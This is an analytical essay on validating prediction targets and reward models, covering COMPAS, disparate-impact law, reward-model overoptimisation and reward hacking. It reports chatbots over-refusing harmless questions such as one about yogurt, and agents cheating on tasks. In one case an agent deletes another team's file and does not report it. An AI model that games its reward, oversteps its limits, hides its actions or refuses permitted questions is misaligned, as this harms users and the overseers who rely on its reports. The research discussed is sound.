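An auditor would need evidence that doesn't come from the police, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed. People forget and lie in surveys, but their errors are unlikely to follow the pattern of police patrols. A developer who has the burden of persuasion should lose if they offer only accuracy at predicting arrests, because that doesn't show that arrests track crime.

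The decision link would still need support even if the model predicted crime perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A judge who raises bail for "high risk" defendants may therefore help make the prediction come true.

Arrest records can still be a good target for some purposes. If the county wanted to forecast how many people its jail would book next year, arrests would be what it needed to predict, and the broken link would not matter.

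### Borsboom's objection

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected in 2004 that this tradition had made validity too complicated. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They treated whether to use the test, and what happens if someone does, as separate questions. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature even if its user draws foolish conclusions from the reading.

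Separating measurement from use helps an auditor focus on what produces the number. An auditor can recognize that arrests depend on patrolling as well as offending without a theory of the consequences of using arrest data. The separation also makes it harder for a developer to defend a bad measure by pointing to a good cause.

Many prediction targets stand for something that doesn't exist independently of the people who define it, as Barocas and Selbst pointed out in their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. People mostly agree on which emails are spam, but creditworthiness is partly a product of how the credit industry has chosen to lend and collect. What counts as a "good employee" similarly depends on what the employer values. An employer that values speed over courtesy has not made a measurement error, and no causal fact could show that it had. Its definition needs a different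 kind of justification, based on what the job is for.

Borsboom's question works well for targets such as crime or illness, where there is a fact that the measurement can get wrong. For other targets, Kane's chain of inferences is more practical, because the last inference requires the employer to defend how it uses the score.

### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer scientists, who mostly judge a model by how well it predicts cases held back from training. Their checklist has seven aspects of validity. The most useful for a target variable is *predictive validity*, which requires a measure to predict related things that played no part in building it. They distinguish this from accuracy on held-back cases.

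They also warn about checking one measure against another that has the same fault. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, and an auditor could mistake that agreement for evidence that the scores are valid.

The best-known dispute about COMPAS shows how easily people overlook the prediction target. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at the same rate. Jacobs and Wallach rightly see this as a disagreement about what fairness means. But both sides relied on official records to decide who had reoffended, so neither calculation could reveal a fault in those records.

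Researchers have argued since at least 2021 that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems, need a similar justification, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. To see how many have one, Bean and colleagues (2025) screened 46,114 articles from six leading venues and examined 445 benchmarks in detail, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on data chosen for convenience. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that more than half either had a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it, and a little under half reported no evidence or rationale for their validity.

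*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes too far, since a benchmark can measure what it should even if nobody has written down why. But a developer with the burden of persuasion can't rely on that possibility. If it defends an objective by citing a better score on a reasoning benchmark, it needs evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning.

Researchers have begun to supply the missing tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether results from 56 benchmarks, including some for safety, agree when the benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing and differ when they are meant to measure different things. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish results question by question, because an average score leaves out the evidence an outsider would need. *Neither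 Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' answers, which matters for reward models too.

Most of this work concerns how to measure a finished system. The two most developed proposals for choosing what to train a system on are a statistical test from 2020 and a list of objections from 2023.

### The Input Accountability Test

*Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2020 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, derives its test from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court case about Alabama's height and weight requirements for prison guards. The state said that guards had to be strong. The Court accepted that strength might be a legitimate requirement, but held that, if so, the prison should test strength directly.

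Their example has six men and six women applying to be guards. Strength runs from 0 to 100, and the job requires 60. The prison can't see strength, so it sets a minimum height, which all the men meet and none of the women do:

| | Strength of applicants who pass | Strength of applicants who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100, 90, 80, 70, 50, 40 | None |
| Women | None | 70, 60, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

Height predicts strength here, since the people who pass are stronger on average. But two women who are strong enough fail and two men who are too weak pass, so all the errors favour men.

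To run the test, an auditor first fixes a legitimate target, in this case strength. The auditor then takes each input to the model and splits it into a part that the target explains and a remainder, the *residual*. For height, using data on existing guards, this means fitting

$$\text{Height}_i=\alpha\,\text{Strength}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

(plus a constant), where $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual for guard $i$. The last step is to check whether the residual differs between women and men:

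$$\varepsilon_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Female}_i+u_i$$

where $u_i$ is whatever remains. If $\beta_1$ is significantly different from zero, height carries information about sex that has nothing to do with strength, and the developer has to remove it from the model. If $\beta_1$ is close to zero, the input stays, even if it leads the prison to hire fewer women.

Bartlett and colleagues tried this on simulated data for 800 guards, 256 of them women. The men's strength averaged 68 and the women's 62. To be about 80% sure that a recruit was strong enough, the prison would need a height cut-off of 5 feet 10 inches. Among 1,200 simulated applicants, that cut-off rejected 93% of the women and 61% of the men.

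Strength could explain some of the gap in these rejection rates, because the women were also weaker on average. The test measures how much it explains. After controlling for strength, women among the existing guards were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet the height cut-off, so height fails the test. The researchers then replaced height with a measurement of muscle mass, which they had simulated as strength plus random error. The remaining gap was about one percentage point and not statistically significant, so muscle mass passes.

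This improves on asking only whether a model is accurate. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that its inputs were not close substitutes for a protected trait and that the algorithm predicted risk. Bartlett and colleagues object that a lender could then use almost any input with some link to credit risk, perhaps even an applicant's neighbourhood. Gillis (2022) notes in *The Input Fallacy* that the department left the provisions on algorithms out of its final rule in 2020.

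### Where the test goes wrong

The test takes the target as given. Suppose the prison has no strength measurements and uses supervisors' ratings instead, and the supervisors rate every woman 10 points too low. If a height-based score also puts every woman 10 points too low, height will pass the test, because the ratings have the same bias and the residual will show no gap.

Bartlett and colleagues recognize this problem and give arrests as an example. Their remedy is to run the test on the target itself, using a second measure the auditor has reason to trust. In their simulation, managers gave women unfairly low performance scores. When the researchers treated those scores as an input and muscle mass as the target, women's scores were nearly nine points lower than muscle mass would explain, which exposed the bias. This is a good check, but it works only if somebody has a better measure, and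 a developer who had one could have trained on it from the start.

The legal part of the test doesn't fill the gap. Bartlett and colleagues list targets that courts or legislatures have accepted, such as creditworthiness for loans and threat to public safety for parole. This list rules out some targets. A lender could make more money by predicting which borrowers won't shop around, but it couldn't use that to justify a disparity, because the accepted target is creditworthiness. But the accepted targets are constructs. No model can train on "threat to public safety", only on a column of data such as arrests, and the extrapolation that fails is the one between that data and the construct.

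The test can also reject fair inputs. Suppose muscle mass measures strength equally well for both sexes, women are six points weaker on average, and random error makes up a fifth of the variation in the prison's strength measurements. The fitted line will then be too flat and will account for only four-fifths of the six-point gap. The remaining 1.2 points will look like bias, and will be statistically significant if the sample of guards is large enough. Supervisor ratings often contain far more random error. Yes-or-no targets such as loan default have a similar problem, because many risky borrowers happen to repay. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using theory to estimate the underlying trait, which helps when a theory of that trait is available.

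The Input Accountability Test can also conflict with the EEOC's check for differential prediction. The EEOC's check compares the job performance of people with the same test score, while the Input Accountability Test compares the scores of people with the same performance. In the earlier example of a hiring test with a 0.3 correlation, one formula fits two groups whose average scores are one standard deviation apart, so the hiring test passes the EEOC's check. But if the groups are equally large, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations remains in the scores after allowing for performance, and the Input Accountability Test rejects the hiring test. This is essentially the COMPAS dispute. A regulator would have to decide which comparison matters before adopting either method.

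Gillis criticizes the wider practice of judging an algorithm by its inputs. She simulated a lender with Boston mortgage data, then removed race and the ten inputs most correlated with it. The gap in predicted default risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but didn't disappear. The remaining inputs can also reveal protected traits in combination. Given one applicant above the area's median age and one below it, her model identified the older one about 84% of the time without using age as an input.

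Bartlett and colleagues reject only the part of an input's correlation with race that the target can't explain, so they are less exposed to this than people who would ban any input that correlates with race. But they still examine inputs one at a time, and two inputs that are each unrelated to sex can reveal it together. They suggest repeating the test on combinations. With 200 inputs there are 19,900 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about 1,000 would fail by chance. It would be simpler to apply the test to the model's final score.

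Removing an input can even hurt the group that the removal is meant to protect. Gillis imagines a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, although discrimination keeps many able minority applicants out of college. A model that includes race can give less weight to a minority applicant's lack of college, which shrinks the predicted gap between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same argument about biased letters from high school teachers. Using race in this way may be illegal, so a lender might not be able to adopt the correction even if it worked.

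Gillis would have regulators test the outcomes of lending algorithms instead of screening their inputs. That would reveal harm that input screening misses, but it wouldn't show whether default was the right thing to predict.

### Objections to the target itself

Wang and colleagues start with the target. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 examples and studied eight closely. They compared what the decision-maker wanted to know with what the model predicted, as in these five:

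| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment, or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone was assessed as high risk |
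| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death, or a lapsed policy |

Several of these targets record other people's decisions. Children enter foster care because officials place them there, so a model trained on placements learns partly what worries officials. If the model also influences which families officials investigate, its predictions can help produce the placements that seem to confirm them. Facebook's tool similarly predicts an assessor's opinion. Future salary has a different fault, since discrimination by an employer could make a borrower look less creditworthy.

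The mismatch between target and goal is one of seven objections. Another is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with bail. The other five are that the people in the training data may differ from those the system judges, that individual futures are hard to predict, that groups may fare differently in ways no technical change can fix, that people need a way to contest decisions, and that they may change their behaviour to suit the score.

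Some of the failures were severe. The health technology company Epic said that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would rank a patient who developed it above one who didn't at least 76% of the time. A 2021 study found that the tool did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no effective way to object. A proposed score for allocating kidneys had a subtler problem. It would have favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant, so people whose kidneys failed young would have been more likely to get one, weakening the incentive for people to look after their kidneys.

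Wang and colleagues write that civil society currently has to show that these systems do harm, and they propose moving the burden to developers and the organisations that deploy the systems. Both would have to answer 27 questions drawn from the objections, and any project whose developer couldn't answer satisfactorily would have to stop. For COMPAS, developers and deployers would have to defend arrests as a measure of crime and show that detention or bail does what the court wants. The Input Accountability Test doesn't require evidence that detention or bail has that effect.

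The rule is also stricter than *Griggs*, because a developer must justify a system even if nobody has shown that it causes harm. Wang and colleagues called the whole category "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft, though in the abstract of their 2024 journal version they wrote instead that it fails "on its own terms". Their evidence for the presumption is eight case studies, in each of which they found concrete or partial support for all seven objections. But they chose the cases for their consequences and drew the objections from past controversies, so the cases are probably worse than average. Partial support is also easy to find for an objection as general as the difficulty of predicting the future.

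### The case for prediction

Some economists argue that many decisions need only a good forecast. You can decide whether to take an umbrella without knowing what causes rain, since carrying it won't change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems are like this, and that they found none where one could identify the best intervention without studying causes. They are right about bail, where the decision affects what the defendant does next. But an intervention can be useful without being the best one. A college that offers tutoring to students likely to drop out may help them even if it doesn't know whether money or childcare would help more.

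A stronger reply is that whatever replaces the algorithm may do worse. Kleinberg and colleagues report that, in New York, an algorithm could in principle allow courts to jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, and that most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic defendants. The estimate has to rely on official records, so the target problem affects it too. But only a large error would wipe out a gain of that size, and under a presumption against prediction, that gain would be lost unless the developer could answer every question.

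Johnson and Zhang similarly argue that officials who write eligibility rules for government programmes by hand often leave the goal vague, choose cut-offs by intuition and never test whether the rule works. Wang and colleagues, who discuss this work, answer that officials could test such rules, and that simple hand-calculated formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Both points are true, but neither shows that officials actually test their rules.

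Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, doubts that algorithms need special rules. He argues that existing discrimination law has answers for most cases, and that it can hold decision-makers accountable without transparency, as it has long done with human ones. His claim about transparency is least convincing for the target variable, because a critic who doesn't know that a tool predicts arrests can see that its scores are unequal but can't tell that the extrapolation from arrests to crime is what they should challenge.

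Nachbar is right, though, that many of these faults are older than computers. Nobody had tested Duke Power's hand-written diploma rule, and a judge who sets bail by instinct may well rely on the same arrest record as COMPAS. Wang and colleagues say they don't regard such methods as automatically legitimate, but they require justification only for the algorithm. A court that had to answer the same questions about its old way of setting bail might find that it had no better evidence about who commits crimes.

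## Validating a reward that a system is trained to maximise

COMPAS only scores defendants, but a reward used in training also shapes the answers it scores. A reward can therefore be good at sorting existing answers and still be bad to train on.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual training rule for reward models comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that the gap between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. An answer with a one-point lead should win 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change these predictions. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the other answers to that prompt, though all of them may be bad.

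The developer wants the reward model to score answers that nobody has compared. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the conditions this requires. One is that raters' preferences are not tied to the prompts they rate, which can fail because people often write their own prompts and then rate the replies. If doctors ask most of the specialist questions and like replies full of jargon, the reward model may learn that specialist questions call for jargon, which would be wrong for a worried patient who asks the same thing. Another condition is that features appear in different combinations. If every work-related prompt in the data got a formal reply, nobody can tell from the data whether people liked the formality.

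Even predicting raters' choices is difficult. *Preference learning in shades of gray* tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The best reached 0.84 when given four extra signals: the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. But better prediction doesn't guarantee a better reward. Length may help predict raters' choices, but if the reward uses it, a chatbot can raise its score by padding its replies.

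### Do raters have stable preferences?

The formula also assumes that people have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often may not have them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

PRISM and PluriHarms are datasets in which people give scores out of 100. Among pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent, meaning that the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

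Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes of inconsistent ratings. Someone may have no opinion, as with the greeting, or may improvise one from whatever comes to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 cases in which a person had rated the same item very differently, the researchers attributed 25 to a missing opinion and 14 to an improvised one. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so we can't use them to estimate how many ratings overall have no real opinion behind them.

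The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps were sensible. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, about 17% of the gaps were above 30 points, which is still a lot. Scores out of 100 are also harder to keep consistent than choices between two answers, and most reward models learn from such choices.

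If the inconsistency is random, a developer can mostly overcome it with more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added enough random noise to change about a third of 300,000 preference labels. Reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, in much the same pattern as those trained on the original labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency isn't random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a developer's choice of raters could decide whether a chatbot learns to treat a request as harmful. But the scale's upper limit may explain the pattern. Someone who scores every prompt at 95 or above can never have a 15-point gap, so raters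 near the top of the scale will look consistent whether or not they have thought about their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

Their proposed tests are more useful than their estimates. A developer can ask the same question again in a later session, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these tests would catch raters who use a word consistently but differently from each other, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. To find such differences, the developer has to interview raters or compare groups statistically. The most widely used preference datasets don't include repeated questions, so nobody can run even the simplest test on them.

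### When half the gain is real, and when almost none is

Now suppose the preferences are sound but the reward model is imperfect. An answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, $s=X+Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then correlate with true quality at 0.71, well above the 0.31 to 0.51 that psychologists have estimated for cognitive tests in hiring.

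If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$E[X\mid s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=\frac{s}{2}$$

This is a simple case of a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses to explain part of its results. On average, half of any gain in score is real, however high the score goes, so an answer that scores 4 is 2 points better than a typical answer.

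The error could instead be heavy-tailed, with everything else unchanged, so that it is usually small but occasionally enormous. One such error has the density $2/\left(\pi(1+z^2)^2\right)$. Its standard deviation is also 1, so the correlation between score and quality is still 0.71. But expected quality now peaks at about 1.5, for scores near 3, then falls to 1.0 at a score of 5 and 0.4 at a score of 10, because a score that extreme is most likely the result of a huge error.

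What this does to the developer depends on how hard they select:

| How the developer uses the score | Average true quality, bell-curve error | Average true quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top half of answers | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Keep the best of 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Keep the best of 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The heavy-tailed score is the better of the two for sorting answers into a better and a worse half, but it is almost useless for picking one answer out of 10,000. Readers couldn't distinguish the two scores from a validation study that reported only the correlation, which is the main result of the studies employers use to defend hiring tests. This limitation is acceptable for an employer who keeps half the applicants, but training a chatbot is more like keeping only the best of a very large number.

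### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully in language models. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked how the gold model's score changed.

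They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method had moved the system from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new system gives every answer exactly as often as the old one did and grows as the two come apart. For best-of-$n$ they used the formula

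$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=100$ this is $4.61-0.99$, or about 3.6. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the reward model's faults start to lower it. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, quality under best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would then give slightly worse results than choosing the best of 100, with 600 times the computation.

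Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-$n$ using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at 60,000. They also found that larger reward models held up better, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Normally distributed error can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the optimised answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where people would stop reading.

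The experiment treated the gold model as correct by definition, so its curves leave out any error caused by a gap between what raters choose and what is good for them.

### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but a developer who uses one still needs to validate what the chatbot is trained to maximise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

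Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, their theory says that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

A developer with little data should train less, because beyond the point where $K$ matches $\log M$, more optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. More data raises this ceiling, but slowly. On this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

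The data half of the formula fitted well when tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, though, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost exactly as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, so I would trust the diminishing returns more than the exact shape. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written. Human raters and full training were left for later work.

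A single cap on divergence would be too strict for one training method or too loose for another, although these results make such a rule look attractive for regulators. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues report that developers can also reduce the damage by combining several reward models or by marking down answers the reward model is unsure about.

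### When can a proxy never mislead?

You might hope to prove that a reward is safe to maximise, however hard the system tries. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would require. They call a proxy *unhackable* if it never prefers one policy to another when the true reward prefers the opposite. (Ties are allowed.)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it never ranks a worse outcome for the owner above a better one, as long as the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't.

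But suppose the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The attic policy scores 1 under the proxy and the other scores 0.9, while the owner would score them 1 and 1.9. The proxy that looked safe now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is indifferent between all of them. The result still holds for only those policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the result is hard to dismiss as a technicality, although the proof covers simpler environments than a conversation.

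Every reward model would fail this standard if it were applied as law. The standard is also stricter than necessary. A proxy fails if it undervalues some very good behaviour that the system would never have discovered, and Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable reward may never be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition that a court could use. A proxy that correlates with the true reward for an existing system is hacked if maximising it produces a system that is worse than the existing one by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a reward with feedback meets this standard. But the definition may be too lenient. In the invented best-of-$n$ example, choosing from 60,000 answers is wasteful and worse than choosing from 100, but it would pass because it still beats the starting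 system.

### A tiny error can do a lot of damage

Developers usually report how accurate a reward model is on comparisons that weren't used to train it. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of convincing but dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies. The true value of that answer is −10, but the reward model scores it at 5, higher than anything else. It scores every other answer correctly. Its average error is 0.00015 points, and almost any test would miss the problem.

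A system that fully maximises this reward will give the dangerous answer every time. Users would see that answer in about 0.1% of replies with best-of-100 sampling and in 45% with best-of-60,000. The reward model is the same in each case, so it makes no sense to call a reward valid without saying how hard the developer will optimise against it.

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, that a policy trained on a reward fitted in the ordinary way can fail even when the fitting works as intended. They also proved that training on a cautious version of the reward succeeds if the data cover the right answers well enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to show that concentrating a chatbot on one fixed reward can amplify any flaws in that reward.

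### The yogurt question

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, tested a method for balancing several rewards, one of which was a harmlessness model trained on HH-RLHF. When they gave harmlessness most of the weight, their chatbots refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores.

The researchers found this by scoring the same answers with a *held-out* reward model, one that had not been used in the training. This model gave the refusals lower scores. They don't report how often the chatbots refused harmless questions, so the example shows that the fault exists but not how large it is.

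The likely cause is the lack of varied combinations that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn about. If most prompts in the harmlessness data were dangerous, refusing was usually the right reply, and the reward model had few chances to learn that refusing can be wrong. Someone who tested the model on more prompts of the same kind would have found it accurate. In Kane's chain of inferences, the step from those prompts to ordinary questions failed.

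Lee and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise on another dataset, BeaverTails, because its prompts are genuinely harmful. That seems a little generous, because one of their BeaverTails examples is a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. Such hunting is legal in many places, but their chatbot refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

Checking against a held-out reward model takes little work because the developer only has to score existing answers. But when the two reward models disagree, the check doesn't show which is right. Anyone can judge the yogurt question, but a disagreement about medical advice requires someone qualified to read the answers. If the held-out model learned from the same raters or the same kind of prompts, it may also have the same fault, and the check would miss it.

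### How often agents cheat

Outsiders can also look at what finished systems do. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test, covering 20 models, measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

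OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These are large departures from what the tasks asked for, and the range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce them. But Gray Swan calls the test "Reward Hacking", which suggests a cause the test can't establish. The agent that deleted the file may have learned in training that finishing fast is rewarded, or it may have been careless. The rates describe only what the agents tend to do, the last of the four layers of an objective. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra presumably differ in data, size and much else besides their rewards, so comparing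 them can't show whether either reward is good or bad. A developer might even have kept a faulty reward and later trained the agent not to cheat.

The rates also depend on the scenarios and on who is checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

The further claim in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is plausible. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. But that study concerns only such models, and Gray Swan's rates alone don't show how an agent acts when more is at stake.

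### What a validation of a reward would need

A developer who has to justify a reward would need at least the following evidence:

| Evidence | What it would reveal | What exists at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, reworded and reordered questions to the same raters | Ratings with no stable preference behind them | The tests exist, but the most widely used datasets lack the repeats |
| Interviews or group comparisons on words such as "helpful" | Raters who are judging different things | Psychologists have the methods |
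| Prompts assigned to raters at random, with good and bad examples of both answering and refusing | Confusion between what people liked and what happened to come with it | Feasible, but many datasets record people rating replies to their own prompts |
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Whether the reward model learned the raters' choices | Common |
| Human grades for the trained system's own answers, at several stages of training | The point at which a higher reward stops meaning better answers | Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues have curves, but with a model in place of people |
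| Human review of the highest-scoring answers | Rare, very large errors | Any developer can do it, since the scores already exist |
| Scores from held-out reward models | Faults that the other models don't share | Available and cheap, as Lee and colleagues' work shows |
| Retraining without the disputed reward | Whether the reward caused the behaviour | Possible for the developer, but expensive |
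| Tests of the finished system on tasks that tempt it to cheat | Departures from the intended task | Gray Swan and AISI run them, but can't trace the results to a reward |

The human grades matter most because only they check the trained system's ordinary answers against something other than another model. If people compare 1,000 of the trained chatbot's answers with the original chatbot's, without knowing which is which, the developer can estimate to within about three percentage points how often people prefer the new answers. Doing this at five stages of training takes 5,000 comparisons, a small fraction of the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

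The graders need to be good and must not share the original raters' taste for flattery. The developer would have to pay experts to grade medical or legal answers, and a single comparison won't be enough to measure effects that build up over months.

The evidence also applies only to the range over which it was collected. If people graded the chatbot's answers up to a divergence of 10 and the developer then trained it to 30, the grades would no longer describe the answers that users get. The developer would have to collect new grades or go back to the version that was graded.

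## The search for a less harmful alternative

Evidence that a reward produces good answers doesn't show that the developer needed that particular reward. The last step of the disparate impact test addresses this problem. Even a justified selection rule fails if the employer refuses a less harmful alternative that serves the same purpose.

The Supreme Court mentioned this step in passing in *Albemarle*, and the 1991 Act doesn't say what counts as an alternative. It refers courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but that law was unsettled. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* points out that in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an appeals court had required employers to show, as part of their justification, that no acceptable alternative existed, and *Albemarle* did not expressly reject this.

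### Why workers lose at this step

Only a handful of Title VII cases have reached the stage of considering a less discriminatory alternative. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang looked for one that the worker ultimately won and found none.

In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin*, rejected applicants suggested that the state could have used multiple-choice questions instead of long written answers. They lost because they had no data on how such a test would perform. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles*, Hispanic auditors had evidence that oral exams would be less discriminatory, but no evidence that the exams would meet the city's standards for hiring on merit. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles*, the fire chief testified that recruits hired under an earlier quota system were just as competent. The court still ruled for the county, partly because the newer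 procedure cost less.

*Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* is the hardest of these decisions to defend. Women who had applied to be firefighters proposed testing stamina as well as strength. As King and Wang describe it, the court thought this would make the exam more effective but found the existing one good enough.

King and Wang regard this record as a failure of the law, even though they are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers. They say the reason is that workers seldom have the data, money or expertise to design a selection procedure. An AI model is harder to redesign than a written exam, but better alternatives to it are probably common, which helps its critics.

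### Equally accurate models with different victims

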